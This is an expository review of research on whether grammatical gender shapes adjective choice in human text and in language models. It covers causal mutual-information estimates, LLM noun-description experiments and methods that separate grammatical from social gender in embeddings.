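$$p(a\mid \mathrm{do}(G=g))=\sum_{n}p(a\mid g,n)\,p(n)$$

The term $p(a\mid g,n)$ is the probability of adjective $a$ for a noun with gender $g$ and meaning $n$. The important part is $p(n)$, how common that meaning is among all nouns. Counting the adjectives of masculine nouns would instead use $p(n\mid g)$, how common the meaning is among masculine nouns.

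In the language of tools and fabrics, counting the adjectives of masculine nouns gives tools a weight of three quarters. The formula instead gives tools and fabrics a weight of one half each for both genders, so the probability of "strong" is $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$ for either gender. Knowing the gender no longer helps to predict the adjective, so the mutual information is zero.

Real nouns don't come sorted into tools and fabrics, so Stańczak and colleagues had to represent meaning with numbers. They did this in two ways:

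- They trained word2vec embeddings on Wikipedia after lemmatizing the text and deleting all the adjectives. The deletion mattered because an embedding that already contained a noun's adjectives couldn't serve as an independent measure of its meaning.
- They used WordNet, a kind of dictionary that links words by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of". They turned each noun's place in this network into a list of 200 numbers. Because lexicographers' links rather than running text determine these numbers, they shouldn't reflect the habits of Wikipedia's writers.

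Stańczak and colleagues used Wikipedia text in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 391 to 953 common inanimate nouns per language. They trained a neural network to predict a noun's adjectives from its meaning and gender. They then set each noun's gender to each possible value in turn and measured how much the predicted adjectives changed.

The table below gives the mutual information in bits before and after controlling for meaning. The third column shows how well each set of meaning vectors (the lists of numbers) matches people's judgments of which words are similar, where 1 is a perfect match.

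| Language | Source of meaning | Match with human judgments | Before control | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | word2vec | 0.38 | 0.526 | 0.000124 |
| German | WordNet | 0.36 | 0.412 | 0.000022 |
| Spanish | word2vec | 0.42 | 0.238 | 0.000046 |
| Spanish | WordNet | 0.23 | 0.418 | 0.000012 |
| Hebrew | word2vec | 0.46 | 0.331 | 0.000803 |
| Hebrew | WordNet | 0.10 | 0.423 | 0.000014 |
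| Polish | word2vec | 0.42 | 0.545 | 0.000165 |
| Polish | WordNet | 0.09 | 0.533 | 0.000001 |
| Portuguese | word2vec | 0.31 | 0.413 | 0.000172 |
| Portuguese | WordNet | 0.28 | 0.414 | 0.000088 |

Every figure falls from at least 0.238 bits to less than 0.001. In the language of tools and fabrics, 0.001 bits would mean that writers chose "strong" for about 52 percent of masculine nouns and 48 percent of feminine ones. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that grammatical gender has no meaningful causal effect on the choice of adjectives in these languages.

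The drop is probably less dramatic than it looks, because the figures before control are surprisingly high. The German figure is more than ten times the 0.031 bits that Williams and colleagues found. They had 10,712 German nouns and 4,129 adjectives, while Stańczak and colleagues had at most 932 nouns but more than 100,000 adjectives, most of them necessarily rare. If you split a few hundred nouns into groups at random, the groups will have different adjectives just because they contain different nouns. This inflates the figure before control but not the one after, which comes from the same nouns with their genders changed, so part of what disappears was never an association with gender.

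### Weak measures of meaning

Some of the meaning vectors are poor. Those from the Polish WordNet barely match human judgments of similarity (0.09), and the Hebrew WordNet is so small that it covers only 12 percent of the word pairs in the test.

In principle, poor vectors should make the effect of gender look too large. If you couldn't tell tools from fabrics, you would have to attribute the whole difference between 65 and 35 percent to gender. Stańczak and colleagues similarly argue that if the vectors contained no information about gender, controlling for them would leave the mutual information unchanged. On this reasoning, the imperfect controls make the near-zero results more convincing.

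But the results don't fit this reasoning. The Polish WordNet has the worst vectors and the smallest remaining effect. In all five languages, the WordNet vectors match human judgments less well than the word2vec vectors do and leave a smaller effect.

Stańczak and colleagues suggest that the word2vec vectors still contain traces of gender, for instance from pronouns, and that these traces inflate the estimate. One would expect them to lower it instead, because if the network can get a noun's gender from its vector, changing the separate gender label should affect its predictions less.

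The network may also have made little use of the gender label. The label is only two or three numbers alongside the hundreds that represent the noun and the adjective, and the training method penalized large weights, which makes a network less likely to rely on a weak clue. A network that doesn't use the label will show almost no effect of gender, even if gender does affect writers' choices. Stańczak and colleagues checked that the network reproduced the overall association between gender and adjectives, but it could have done that from the meaning vectors alone. A more informative check would be to add an artificial effect of known size to the data, for example by making "soft" slightly more common with feminine nouns, and see whether the method recovers it.

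### A negligible effect that is statistically significant

The abstract describes the relationship that remains after controlling for meaning as "near zero and insignificant", but the body of the paper reports a statistically significant difference in all five languages, with both kinds of meaning vector.

To test the effect, Stańczak and colleagues shuffled the gender labels at random, retrained the network and recalculated the effect, repeating the whole process 2,000 times. If gender made no difference once meaning was held constant, the real labels should have produced no larger an effect than the shuffled ones, but they produced a larger effect than at least 95 percent of the shuffles.

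These statements conflict only if "insignificant" has its statistical meaning. A statistically significant effect is unlikely to be produced by chance, but it can still be tiny if there is enough data. In their discussion, Stańczak and colleagues say that the effect differs significantly from the effect with shuffled labels but is minuscule in absolute terms. The abstract is accurate if "insignificant" means too small to matter, though most readers of a statistical paper will take it to mean that the test found nothing.

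An earlier version of the work, in Stańczak's doctoral thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2023), is even easier to misread because it reverses the usual definition of a p-value. The thesis defines it as the share of shuffles that gave a weaker result than the real labels. It reports a p-value of 1.0 for every language, which means that the real labels gave a stronger result than every shuffle. Under the usual definition, 1.0 would mean no evidence of an effect.

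How small the effect is depends on the calculation. Training a network thousands of times is slow, so the published test used only 100 adjectives. The average gap between real and shuffled labels ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0103 bits. The largest gap was for German with WordNet vectors, where the main estimate was only 0.00002 bits. Since mutual information can't be negative, the effect with real labels in this test must have been at least 0.0103 bits. In the language of tools and fabrics, that would be like calling 56 percent of masculine nouns and 44 percent of feminine nouns strong, which is a weak tendency but not practically zero.

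This one figure deserves little weight. The German gap was only 0.0003 bits with word2vec vectors but over thirty times larger with WordNet, and nothing about the German language can explain that discrepancy. A detectable difference could also come from the lemmatizing software. If it failed to strip the endings from a few adjectives, agreement would connect them to gender without any choice by the writer. The test still rules out the simplest reading of the abstract, that gender adds nothing detectable once meaning is known.

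An average over hundreds of nouns may also hide a stronger effect in a few of them. Stańczak and colleagues suggest looking separately at nouns for artefacts or body parts. They add that other kinds of text, such as Reddit posts, might give different results. Wikipedia articles probably describe bridges as "medieval" or "two-lane" more often than as "elegant" or "sturdy".

### When gender has already shaped the meaning

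A more basic objection is that the causal model allows meaning to affect gender but not gender to affect meaning, which is what the neo-Whorfian hypothesis proposes. On this view, Spanish speakers who learn that *puente* ("bridge") is masculine would come to think of bridges as sturdier, and sturdiness would become part of what the word means to them. Holding the meaning constant would then also hold constant what gender had changed, so the calculation would miss the effect.

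The numbers for tools and fabrics could also arise if gender did affect the choice of adjectives. Suppose that all the nouns name similar household objects with randomly assigned genders, and that gender leads speakers to think of three quarters of the masculine objects and one quarter of the feminine ones as tool-like. They then call 80 percent of the tool-like objects and 20 percent of the rest strong. "Strong" again goes with 65 percent of masculine nouns and 35 percent of feminine ones. If you control for whether people think of an object as tool-like, gender again appears to have no effect, even though it caused the whole difference this time. The data are identical in both cases, so no calculation can tell them apart without outside information about what causes what.

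The correlations with Turkish and Japanese embeddings provide some of that information. Spanish grammar can't have changed what a word means in Turkish, so where Turkish meanings predict Spanish genders, the connection can't be entirely due to Spanish speakers' ideas about masculine and feminine things. Gender may still influence meaning as well.

Ordinary word embeddings contain traces of grammatical gender. *Testing a Distributional Account of Grammatical Gender Effects on Semantic Gender Perception* (Flint and Ivanova, 2024) compared 36 nouns that have opposite genders in Spanish and German, such as the words for bridge, key, sun and moon. In each language, the embeddings of masculine nouns were relatively closer to the word for "man" and those of feminine nouns to the word for "woman". Masculine nouns were also relatively closer to adjectives that people associate with men, and feminine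 nouns to adjectives associated with women, though this effect was much smaller in German than in Spanish. The objects can't explain these patterns, because the same object has opposite genders in the two languages.

Onnis and Lim (2024), in *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages*, found the same tendency across 26 languages, using reference words such as "male" and "female". They propose that grammatical gender adds masculine and feminine features to the meanings of words.

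If an embedding accurately represents what a word means to people, this supports the objection, because controlling for the embedding would partly control for gender. But the lean towards "man" could come entirely from grammatical agreement, without Spanish speakers associating bridges with men. Kann's results make this likely, since almost all the information about gender disappeared when the surrounding words lost their endings.

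Stańczak and colleagues also removed those endings and deleted the adjectives, so their word2vec vectors should contain much less information about gender than ordinary embeddings do. The objection is even weaker against the WordNet vectors, because a bridge is a kind of structure in both German and Spanish, whatever its connotations. If Spanish speakers thought of bridges as sturdier because *puente* is masculine, WordNet wouldn't record it, and controlling for WordNet wouldn't hide it. It should then have appeared as an effect of gender, but the WordNet estimates are the lowest of all. This would be a strong reply if the WordNet vectors were better and it were clear that the network used the gender label.

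None of this settles what language models learn, because their training text still has the endings that researchers strip out.

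## How language models describe masculine and feminine nouns

Grammatical agreement alone could lead a model to associate *puente* ("bridge") with men, even if no Spanish writer does. To find out, Mihaylov and Shtedritski had a model describe hundreds of things in ten languages, then compared the adjectives it used for masculine and feminine nouns. They found that a simple program could guess a noun's gender from these adjectives about 62 percent of the time.

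### How the experiment worked

The languages were Bulgarian, Czech, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Italian, Latvian, Portuguese and Spanish. Mihaylov and Shtedritski took German and Spanish nouns from lists of common words. For the other eight languages, they kept only nouns with the same English translation as a noun on the German or Spanish list, so the ten lists cover many of the same things. They left out neuter nouns, which some of the languages don't have. The lists ranged from 830 nouns in Hindi to 2,919 in Italian.

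Most of the descriptions came from Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Meta's Llama-2-7B, which is the same size, gave similar results. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards.

The prompt, written in the noun's own language, asked for adjectives that describe the word and included two worked examples. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so Mihaylov and Shtedritski ran the prompt 50 times for each noun and kept the 50 most frequent adjectives. They then calculated each adjective's masculine share:

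$$r_m(a)=\frac{\text{number of masculine nouns described as } a}{\text{number of all nouns described as } a}$$

If the model called 40 nouns "elegant" and 12 of them were masculine, the masculine share of "elegant" would be 0.3. In Spanish, the model used "intricate" and "desolate" mostly for feminine nouns, and "dedicated" and "brave" mostly for masculine ones. "Dedicated" and "brave" sound more like descriptions of people than of objects, and the main experiment included nouns for people.

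To guess a noun's gender from its adjectives, Mihaylov and Shtedritski translated the adjectives into English with Google Translate. Spanish *bonito* and *bonita* both became "pretty", so the ending no longer revealed the gender. They replaced each English adjective with its word embedding and added up the embeddings for each noun, giving frequent adjectives more weight. An adjective in half the answers counted five to six times as much as one in a single answer. They then trained a small neural network on 90 percent of the nouns to classify these sums as masculine or feminine, and tested it on the rest.

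Translation may not remove every trace of agreement. Spanish *guapo* and *guapa* are two forms of one adjective, but a translator may turn the first into "handsome" and the second into "pretty". If the model made its adjectives agree with the nouns, a few such pairs would help the classifier for purely grammatical reasons. Reducing the adjectives to their dictionary forms before translating them would have prevented this.

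### Accuracy and the balance of genders

Mihaylov and Shtedritski trained one classifier per language. They also trained classifiers on nine languages at a time and tested each on the tenth. The table gives both sets of results in percent. The first column of figures is the score for always guessing the more common gender. Each "mean" is the average of the accuracies for masculine and feminine nouns.

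| Language | Always guessing the common gender | Accuracy, same language | Mean, same language | Accuracy, language left out | Mean, language left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 59.3 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| Czech | 63.0 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| French | 64.0 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| German | 53.4 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
| Greek | 53.3 | 69.0 | 70.2 | 60.6 | 61.6 |
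| Hindi | 51.2 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Italian | 76.0 | 68.2 | 63.7 | 60.1 | 58.6 |
| Latvian | 57.3 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 51.7 | 55.5 |
| Portuguese | 63.4 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 62.7 |
| Spanish | 51.0 | 63.3 | 63.8 | 58.8 | 58.4 |

The Italian classifier was 68 percent accurate, but 76 percent of the Italian nouns are masculine, so a program that always answered "masculine" would do better. The same-language classifiers for Czech, French and Portuguese also scored below this baseline. Kann required classifiers to beat the baseline when testing embeddings from lemmatized text, and these four would fail that test.

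The standard may be too harsh here. Mihaylov and Shtedritski write that they dropped some nouns to even out the genders. Training on equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns doesn't reward a classifier for favouring "masculine", so the classifier can't benefit from a masculine majority among the test nouns. But they can't have evened out the test nouns. In Italian, the classifier was right about 73.0 percent of masculine nouns and 54.3 percent of feminine ones, so its overall accuracy of 68.2 percent is possible only if about 74 percent of the test nouns were masculine.

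The mean of the two accuracies avoids the problem, because any strategy that ignores the adjectives scores 50 percent on average. All ten same-language classifiers did better than guessing on this measure, averaging 62 percent.

Some of the individual results are uncertain, and the paper gives no margins of error. The Hindi classifier was tested on only about 83 nouns and got about 45 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in four. The Greek and Bulgarian results and the average across the ten languages are much too high for chance to be a likely explanation.

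Mihaylov and Shtedritski repeated the same-language test without nouns for people, such as "uncle" and "engineer". Average accuracy barely changed, from 62.3 to 62.2 percent. Accuracy rose from 60.0 to 63.8 percent in German but fell from 63.3 to 55.3 percent in Spanish. With at most 176 Spanish test nouns, 55.3 percent isn't clearly better than guessing. Spanish, one of the two languages in the original bridge example, has the weakest result for inanimate nouns of the ten languages.

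### Guessing gender from meaning

The classifier shows that the adjectives contain some information about grammatical gender, but not that masculine nouns get manly adjectives and feminine nouns get womanly ones. It could use any pattern that helps, including ones unrelated to men and women. If a language's words for fruit were mostly feminine, for example, "sweet" and "ripe" would help it identify feminine nouns.

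Fifty adjectives also reveal a lot about the thing they describe. Someone who reads "transparent", "fragile" and "tall" may well guess that the thing is a bottle. The sum of the adjectives' embeddings is therefore a rough summary of the noun's meaning, and the correlations in *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* show that meaning alone can help to predict gender. A classifier could thus do better than chance even if a noun's gender had no effect on how the model described the object.

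Mihaylov and Shtedritski could have helped separate the two explanations by asking the model to describe the same things in English and trying to predict the Spanish genders from those descriptions. If English adjectives for words like "bridge" and "key" had predicted Spanish gender just as well, the Spanish noun's gender would have added nothing to the descriptions. Fatemi and colleagues included Farsi speakers in their human experiment for the same purpose, but Mihaylov and Shtedritski report no such comparison.

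A test in an appendix comes closest to checking whether the adjectives match people's ideas of masculine and feminine. It compares the classifier's answers with the genders that native English speakers perceive in words. The two agreed 55 percent of the time for Mistral-7B and 65 percent for Llama-2-7B. The paper doesn't explain who the speakers were or which words they judged. The round percentages would fit a test of only 20 words. In a test that small, 65 percent would be 13 matches, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight.

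### Transfer between languages

Mihaylov and Shtedritski were most surprised that classifiers also worked on languages they had not been trained on. The results ranged from 48.8 percent in Hindi to 62.8 percent in Portuguese, and they conclude that models "are biased similarly" in different languages.

They write that transfer works better than random even for Greek, Hindi and Latvian. Their own table supports this for Greek but contradicts it for Hindi, where accuracy was 48.8 percent, slightly worse than chance. Accuracy for Latvian was hardly better, at 51.7 percent, and the classifier labelled about three quarters of the nouns masculine, although most of them are feminine. It was right about 81.2 percent of masculine nouns and 29.7 percent of feminine ones. The mean of those two figures is still above 50 percent, so the adjectives may have helped a little.

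Even where transfer works, the model needn't associate masculine nouns with men. The Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and French words for "moon" (*luna*, *luna*, *lua* and *lune*) are all feminine. Suppose the model calls the moon "bright", "round" and "distant" in every language. A classifier trained on Italian, Portuguese and French would learn that these adjectives go with a feminine noun, and could then correctly classify Spanish *luna* as feminine just by recognising a description of the moon.

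Related languages tend to sort inanimate nouns into genders in similar ways. *Measuring the Similarity of Grammatical Gender Systems by Comparing Partitions* (McCarthy, Williams and colleagues, 2020) compared how languages classify the same inanimate nouns, using a score that is 1 for identical systems and averages 0 for random ones. The Romance languages resembled one another, as did the Slavic languages, but the resemblance between a Romance and a Slavic language was no greater than chance. Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with better estimates for ten European languages and again found significant similarity within each family. The only significant pair across families was Bulgarian and Spanish.

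Four of the ten languages in the adjective experiment are Romance and two are Slavic. Portuguese and Bulgarian, which both have relatives in the set, had the best transfer results. But family resemblance can't fully explain the results, because French transferred poorly despite having three close relatives in the set, and Greek transferred fairly well even though it has none.

A noun's meaning can also help predict its gender in an unrelated language. In *Cross-lingual Embeddings Reveal Universal and Lineage-Specific Patterns in Grammatical Gender Assignment*, Veeman, Allassonnière-Tang and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on nouns' embeddings rather than on descriptions from a model. The classifiers transferred among 22 Indo-European languages, though less well between distant relatives. They also did better than chance between Indo-European languages and two Afro-Asiatic ones, even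 when tested only on inanimate nouns. If adjectives simply reflect what a noun means, we would therefore expect the kind of transfer that Mihaylov and Shtedritski observed.

More recent work on an actual language model supports this. Schröter and Basirat (2025), in *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, studied mBERT, an early model trained on 104 languages. They measured how much its internal representations of nouns in one language helped predict gender in another. German and Russian nouns were nearly as informative about Italian gender as about gender in their own languages. The information was easiest to extract from the model's upper layers, which tend to represent meaning more than spelling. Schröter and Basirat conclude that shared features of meaning drive the transfer between languages. Their evidence is less direct than it could be, because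 they took the nouns from whole sentences, where articles and adjectives can also reveal gender.

Nouns for people can also help a classifier transfer to a new language. The word for "father" is masculine in all ten languages, and a classifier that learns to recognise fathers in nine of them will recognise them in the tenth. Mihaylov and Shtedritski removed such nouns only from the same-language test, so nobody knows how much they contributed to transfer.

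A better test would divide the data by concept as well as by language. If "moon" was among the test nouns, the training data would contain no descriptions of the moon in any language. The classifier could still use broader patterns in meaning, such as a tendency for nouns for fruit to be feminine, but it could no longer succeed by recognising a particular thing.

Mihaylov and Shtedritski also compared languages using a method that didn't require a classifier. For each pair of languages, they listed the masculine share of every adjective the two had in common, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists. The scores were high among the Romance languages, Bulgarian, Czech and German, and low for Greek, Hindi and Latvian.

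The cosine is a poor choice here because masculine shares are never negative, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. If the shares in both languages averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15 and were unrelated, the cosine would still be about 0.92. A correlation, which measures each share relative to the average, would be close to zero. The low scores for Greek, Hindi and Latvian may also be misleading, because these languages have the three shortest noun lists, and shares calculated from fewer nouns vary more by chance, which lowers the cosine.

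### The example prompts and the missing bridge

The prompt's two worked examples described a bottle with adjectives including "elegant", "thin" and "fragile", and a stone with adjectives including "strong", "solid" and "sturdy". Three of these words also appear in Mihaylov and Shtedritski's account of the original experiment with human speakers, in which Spanish speakers described bridges as "strong" and "sturdy" and German speakers described them as "elegant" and "beautiful".

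Both examples came before every noun, so they can't by themselves have made the model treat masculine and feminine nouns differently. They may still have made it more likely to contrast delicate things with sturdy ones. In German this contrast coincides with gender, since *Flasche* ("bottle") is feminine and *Stein* ("stone") is masculine. The German prompt therefore shows the pattern under study, with an elegant feminine noun and a sturdy masculine one, and language models are good at continuing a pattern from a couple of examples. In Spanish, *botella* and *piedra* are both feminine, so the prompt doesn't contain this pattern.

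If the examples mattered, the effect should be stronger in German than in Spanish. Excluding nouns for people, it was 63.8 percent in German and 55.3 percent in Spanish, but with so few test nouns, a gap of that size could easily be chance. A simple way to settle this would be to rerun the experiment without examples or with the adjectives swapped.

Although its title mentions a bridge, the paper reports no result for "bridge". The word appears in the discussion of the human experiment, as the standard example of how German and Spanish speakers supposedly differ. Saeed and colleagues later mistook this example for a finding, writing that Mihaylov and Shtedritski showed models describing *die Brücke* as "beautiful" and *el puente* as "strong".

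Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, also overstate the study's evidence. They cite its "high prediction accuracy" as strong confirmation that social associations and other noise contaminate models' representations of inanimate nouns. The accuracy averaged 62 percent, which isn't high when guessing would give 50. Even a much higher accuracy wouldn't show whether the adjectives reflected stereotypes or just the things described.

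Mihaylov and Shtedritski did not test translation or metaphor, which they mention only as suggestions in their discussion. They used Google Translate as a tool but did not examine whether a noun's gender affected its output.

### Models as substitutes for human speakers

Mihaylov and Shtedritski hoped that models might offer a cheaper and more ethical alternative to experiments on people. They also thought models might give more consistent results, since the conflicting findings of the human experiments could be due to differences in participants and settings. They accept that their results apply only to models, and they leave it to future work to test whether a model's associations predict those of speakers.

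A language model learns about bridges only from text, in which articles and adjectives agree with the noun's gender, whereas Spanish speakers also see and use bridges. A clear gender effect in a model would therefore be evidence about its training text, but not about how Spanish speakers think of bridges.

A multilingual model also differs greatly from a person who speaks one language. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* examined Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and found that the same internal features often represent a grammatical concept, such as gender or number, in many languages. Switching off only the features shared between languages reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these concepts to nearly chance level. A model that answers in Spanish therefore also draws on what it learned from German and Italian. This could blur a real difference between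 Spanish and German, or carry an association from one language into another whose speakers don't have it.

Changing the language of a prompt may change little else about a model's answers. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) describes psychological tasks given to American and Chinese models in both English and Chinese. Chinese prompts didn't reliably produce the style of thinking that psychologists associate with Chinese participants, and English prompts didn't reliably produce the corresponding Western style. A model prompted in Spanish may likewise not answer as a Spanish speaker would.

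Models can also exaggerate a human tendency. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) reports a task in which people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose Spanish articles for English nouns. For inanimate nouns with masculine translations, people chose the article matching the Spanish gender 89 percent of the time, and the model did so 96 percent of the time. For feminine nouns, the figures were 62 and 80 percent. The gap between people and the model was widest for feminine nouns whose Spanish ending shows their gender, such as *frontera* ("border"), at 55 percent for people and 88 percent for the model. The model shared people's general preference for masculine articles, but its results would have been a poor estimate of how often people match the Spanish gender.

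That task tests knowledge of Spanish grammar rather than ideas about objects, but it's among the closest things to a follow-up on a newer model. Nobody seems to have repeated the adjective experiment on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, and Mihaylov and Shtedritski say it's unclear whether larger models would behave the same way.

A German study does suggest that newer models are sensitive to grammatical gender when they write about people. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked eight models to write about a person, using prompts without stereotypes. With GPT-4o and two other models, the gender of the invented person matched the grammatical gender in the prompt about 80 percent of the time. Claude made the person a woman in 93 percent of its texts, so grammar could have had little effect. However, a German reader may take a masculine or feminine form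 as a clue to a person's gender, which isn't possible with an object such as a bridge.

Fifty answers from one model about a noun aren't equivalent to answers from 50 people. They all come from a single system with one training history, so more runs measure that system more precisely but don't show how others would answer. More runs also don't make up for having too few nouns, because a thousand descriptions of bridges still cover only one masculine noun.

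### A test that would settle the question

*The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* asks the question that needs answering: if a noun had a different gender but kept its meaning, would its adjectives change? The easiest way to approximate this with a language model is to use nouns that have opposite genders in two languages. A good test would need many nouns that are masculine in Spanish but feminine in German, like "bridge", and many that are the reverse, like "key".

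Flint and Ivanova came close to this design in an experiment with people. Using the 36 nouns from their study of embeddings, they analysed answers from 432 speakers of Spanish, German or English, each tested in their own language. For every noun, participants saw one adjective associated with men and one associated with women, and chose the better description. Compared with English speakers, Spanish speakers more often chose the adjective that matched the noun's gender. German speakers showed the same tendency, but it was not significant.

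On the Spanish list, the six masculine adjectives included *masculino* and the six feminine ones included *femenino*, which are also the Spanish names for the two grammatical genders. Participants saw every masculine adjective paired with every feminine one, so 11 of the 36 pairs contained at least one of these words. A participant asked whether *masculino* suits *puente* may simply have reported the noun's grammatical gender. The German list had no such obvious labels, which might be why the German effect was weaker.

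Flint and Ivanova suggest multilingual language models as a next step. A model would describe each thing freely, in both languages, from a prompt without worked examples. Researchers would reduce the adjectives to dictionary form before translating them, so that agreement couldn't reveal the noun's gender. People who hadn't seen the nouns would then rate each adjective on a scale from very feminine to very masculine, as in Fatemi and colleagues' experiment. These ratings would test for the pattern that the theory predicts, whereas a classifier can use any pattern.

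If another model did the rating, its ratings might not match people's. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) compared 16 models with human raters and found that the models only partly reproduced people's sense of which physical descriptions sound masculine or feminine. A predictor trained on the human ratings did fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 on new ratings, so a similar tool might work for objects once enough people had rated suitable adjectives.

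Let $B$ be the average masculinity rating of the adjectives for nouns like "bridge", and $K$ the average for nouns like "key". The effect of gender is then:

$$g=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(B_{\text{Spanish}}-B_{\text{German}})-(K_{\text{Spanish}}-K_{\text{German}})\right]$$

Suppose that on a seven-point scale the bridge group scores 4.6 in Spanish and 4.3 in German, and the key group scores 4.2 and 4.1. The differences are 0.3 and 0.1, and the effect of gender is half the gap between them, or 0.1. Comparing the same things across the two languages removes the influence of what the things are like. Subtracting the key group's difference from the bridge group's removes any general tendency for the model's Spanish adjectives to sound more masculine than its German ones.

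This design still can't separate grammar from culture. Xiao and Li observe that Spanish literature often associates the moon (*luna*, feminine) with softness and emotion, and the sun (*sol*, masculine) with strength. A model that repeated those associations would show an effect of gender, even if it had learned them from poems about the moon and not from the article *la*. The nouns' genders may have led Spanish poets to make those associations, but that would not show that the model learned them from grammar.

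Invented nouns would avoid the problem. Researchers could describe an imaginary tool to a model, calling it *el calube* in half the trials and *la calube* in the other half, while keeping its size, material and use the same. The two prompts would form a minimal pair, identical except for gender. Spanish nouns ending in *-e* can be masculine, like *puente*, or feminine, like *llave* ("key"), so the noun itself wouldn't favour either version. The method looks feasible, since Schröter and Basirat cite work by Sukumaran and colleagues in which language models learned the gender of new nouns from very few examples. If the model called *el calube* sturdier than *la calube*, only the gender could be responsible.

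A few sentences in a prompt may not be enough to create an association that a real noun acquires over millions of sentences. For a more thorough test, researchers could train two small models on the same Spanish text, after changing the gender of half the inanimate nouns in one copy. In that copy, *el puente* ("the bridge") would become *la puente*, and its adjectives would become feminine. If the two models then described bridges alike, grammatical agreement alone would not be enough to make a model describe them as sturdy or elegant. Researchers could not run this experiment on people, because a child learns a first language only once.

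## Separating grammar from stereotype in a model's word associations

Many tests for gender bias use a model's word embeddings rather than its answers. If "nurse" is closer to words for women than to words for men, the model has probably picked up a stereotype. Researchers designed these tests for English, and they are unreliable in Spanish because gender agreement alone can place *mesa* ("table") close to words for women.

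### Association scores

The usual measure is an association score. You choose a set $A$ of words for men and a set $B$ of words for women, then subtract a word's average similarity to $B$ from its average similarity to $A$:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means the word $w$ is closer to the words for men, and a negative score means it is closer to the words for women.

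English "table" might have a cosine of 0.21 with "man", 0.19 with "he", and 0.20 with both "woman" and "she". Both averages are 0.20, so the score is zero. Spanish *mesa* might have cosines of 0.20 with *hombre* ("man") and 0.16 with *él* ("he"), but 0.29 with *mujer* ("woman") and 0.25 with *ella* ("she"). The averages are 0.18 and 0.27, so the score is −0.09. A score like that would suggest a stereotype for English "nurse", but for *mesa* it may come entirely from grammatical agreement.

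Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* that the score is also misleading for Spanish nouns for people. *Enfermera* means a female nurse, so it should be close to words for women. The researchers therefore compare how far the masculine and feminine forms of a noun lean in opposite directions. If *doctor* scores 0.20 and *doctora* scores −0.30, the 0.10 difference in size counts as bias.

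Zhou and colleagues found that, in embeddings trained on Spanish Wikipedia, feminine job titles were more strongly associated with women than masculine ones were with men. When they placed English and Spanish words in a shared embedding space, "lawyer" was closer to *abogado* (a male lawyer) than to *abogada* (a female one), while "nurse" was closer to *enfermera* than to *enfermero*.

Grammar can substantially affect these measurements. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that grammatical gender affected embeddings more than topical bias, the association of certain subjects with men or women. Lemmatizing the text may weaken both effects, so it could remove part of the bias a researcher wants to measure. It also doesn't help with a model already trained on unlemmatized text.

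### Removing the grammatical direction

Zhou and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which relies on directions in the embedding space. You can describe any word by how far its embedding lies along a chosen direction, just as you can describe any town by how far north it lies.

To represent social gender, they took the main direction in which the words in pairs like *hombre* and *mujer* differ. For grammatical gender, they collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine common nouns and used linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates two groups. On nouns not used in the analysis, this second direction predicted grammatical gender with 92 percent accuracy in Spanish and 83 percent in French.

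The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so they overlapped. That's unsurprising, since *mujer* is a feminine noun and also means a woman. Zhou and colleagues removed the overlap by subtracting from the man–woman direction $d_{\text{pairs}}$ the part that lies along the grammatical direction $d_g$, which has length 1:

$$d_{\text{social}}=d_{\text{pairs}}-(d_{\text{pairs}}\cdot d_g)\,d_g$$

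Subtracting a part this way is called projecting it out. On the corrected direction, Spanish nouns for things, such as the words for "map" and "spoon", lay near zero, while masculine and feminine job titles stayed on opposite sides of zero.

The nouns used to find the grammatical direction apparently included words for people, such as "woman", so that direction may also reflect some social gender. Xiao and Li avoided this by using only inanimate nouns. They also applied the method to language models rather than the older word embeddings that Zhou and colleagues had studied.

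Xiao and Li used GPT-5.3-mini to generate common nouns and removed unsuitable ones by hand, which left 5,988 nouns in Spanish and 5,998 in French. They put each noun into ten bland template sentences that described it as something mentioned or observed, and they also collected sentences from Wikipedia. They found the grammatical direction in three ways, the simplest of which was to subtract the average vector for feminine nouns from the average for masculine nouns. They then projected this direction out of every word's vector.

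In a simplified example, each word is represented by only two numbers, the grammatical direction is (1, 0), and the uncorrected man–woman direction is (0.6, 0.8). If *mesa* ("table") is at (−0.5, 0), it scores −0.3 on the man–woman direction, which places it on the woman side. Projecting out the grammatical direction moves it to (0, 0), where it scores zero and loses its apparent gender. If *actor* is at (0.5, 0.75) and *actriz* ("actress") is at (−0.5, −0.75), the same projection changes their scores from 0.9 and −0.9 to 0.6 and −0.6. The two words remain distinct, but the gap between them shrinks by a third.

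Xiao and Li's two main measures correspond to these two outcomes. The first is how much of the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns disappears, and the second is how much of the gap remains between the members of 100 pairs of job titles like *actor* and *actriz*. A combined score, the harmonic mean of the two, is low if either is low. At one point they describe measuring both gaps along the direction they have just removed, where every word would score zero, but their results make sense only under a later definition, which uses the man–woman direction.

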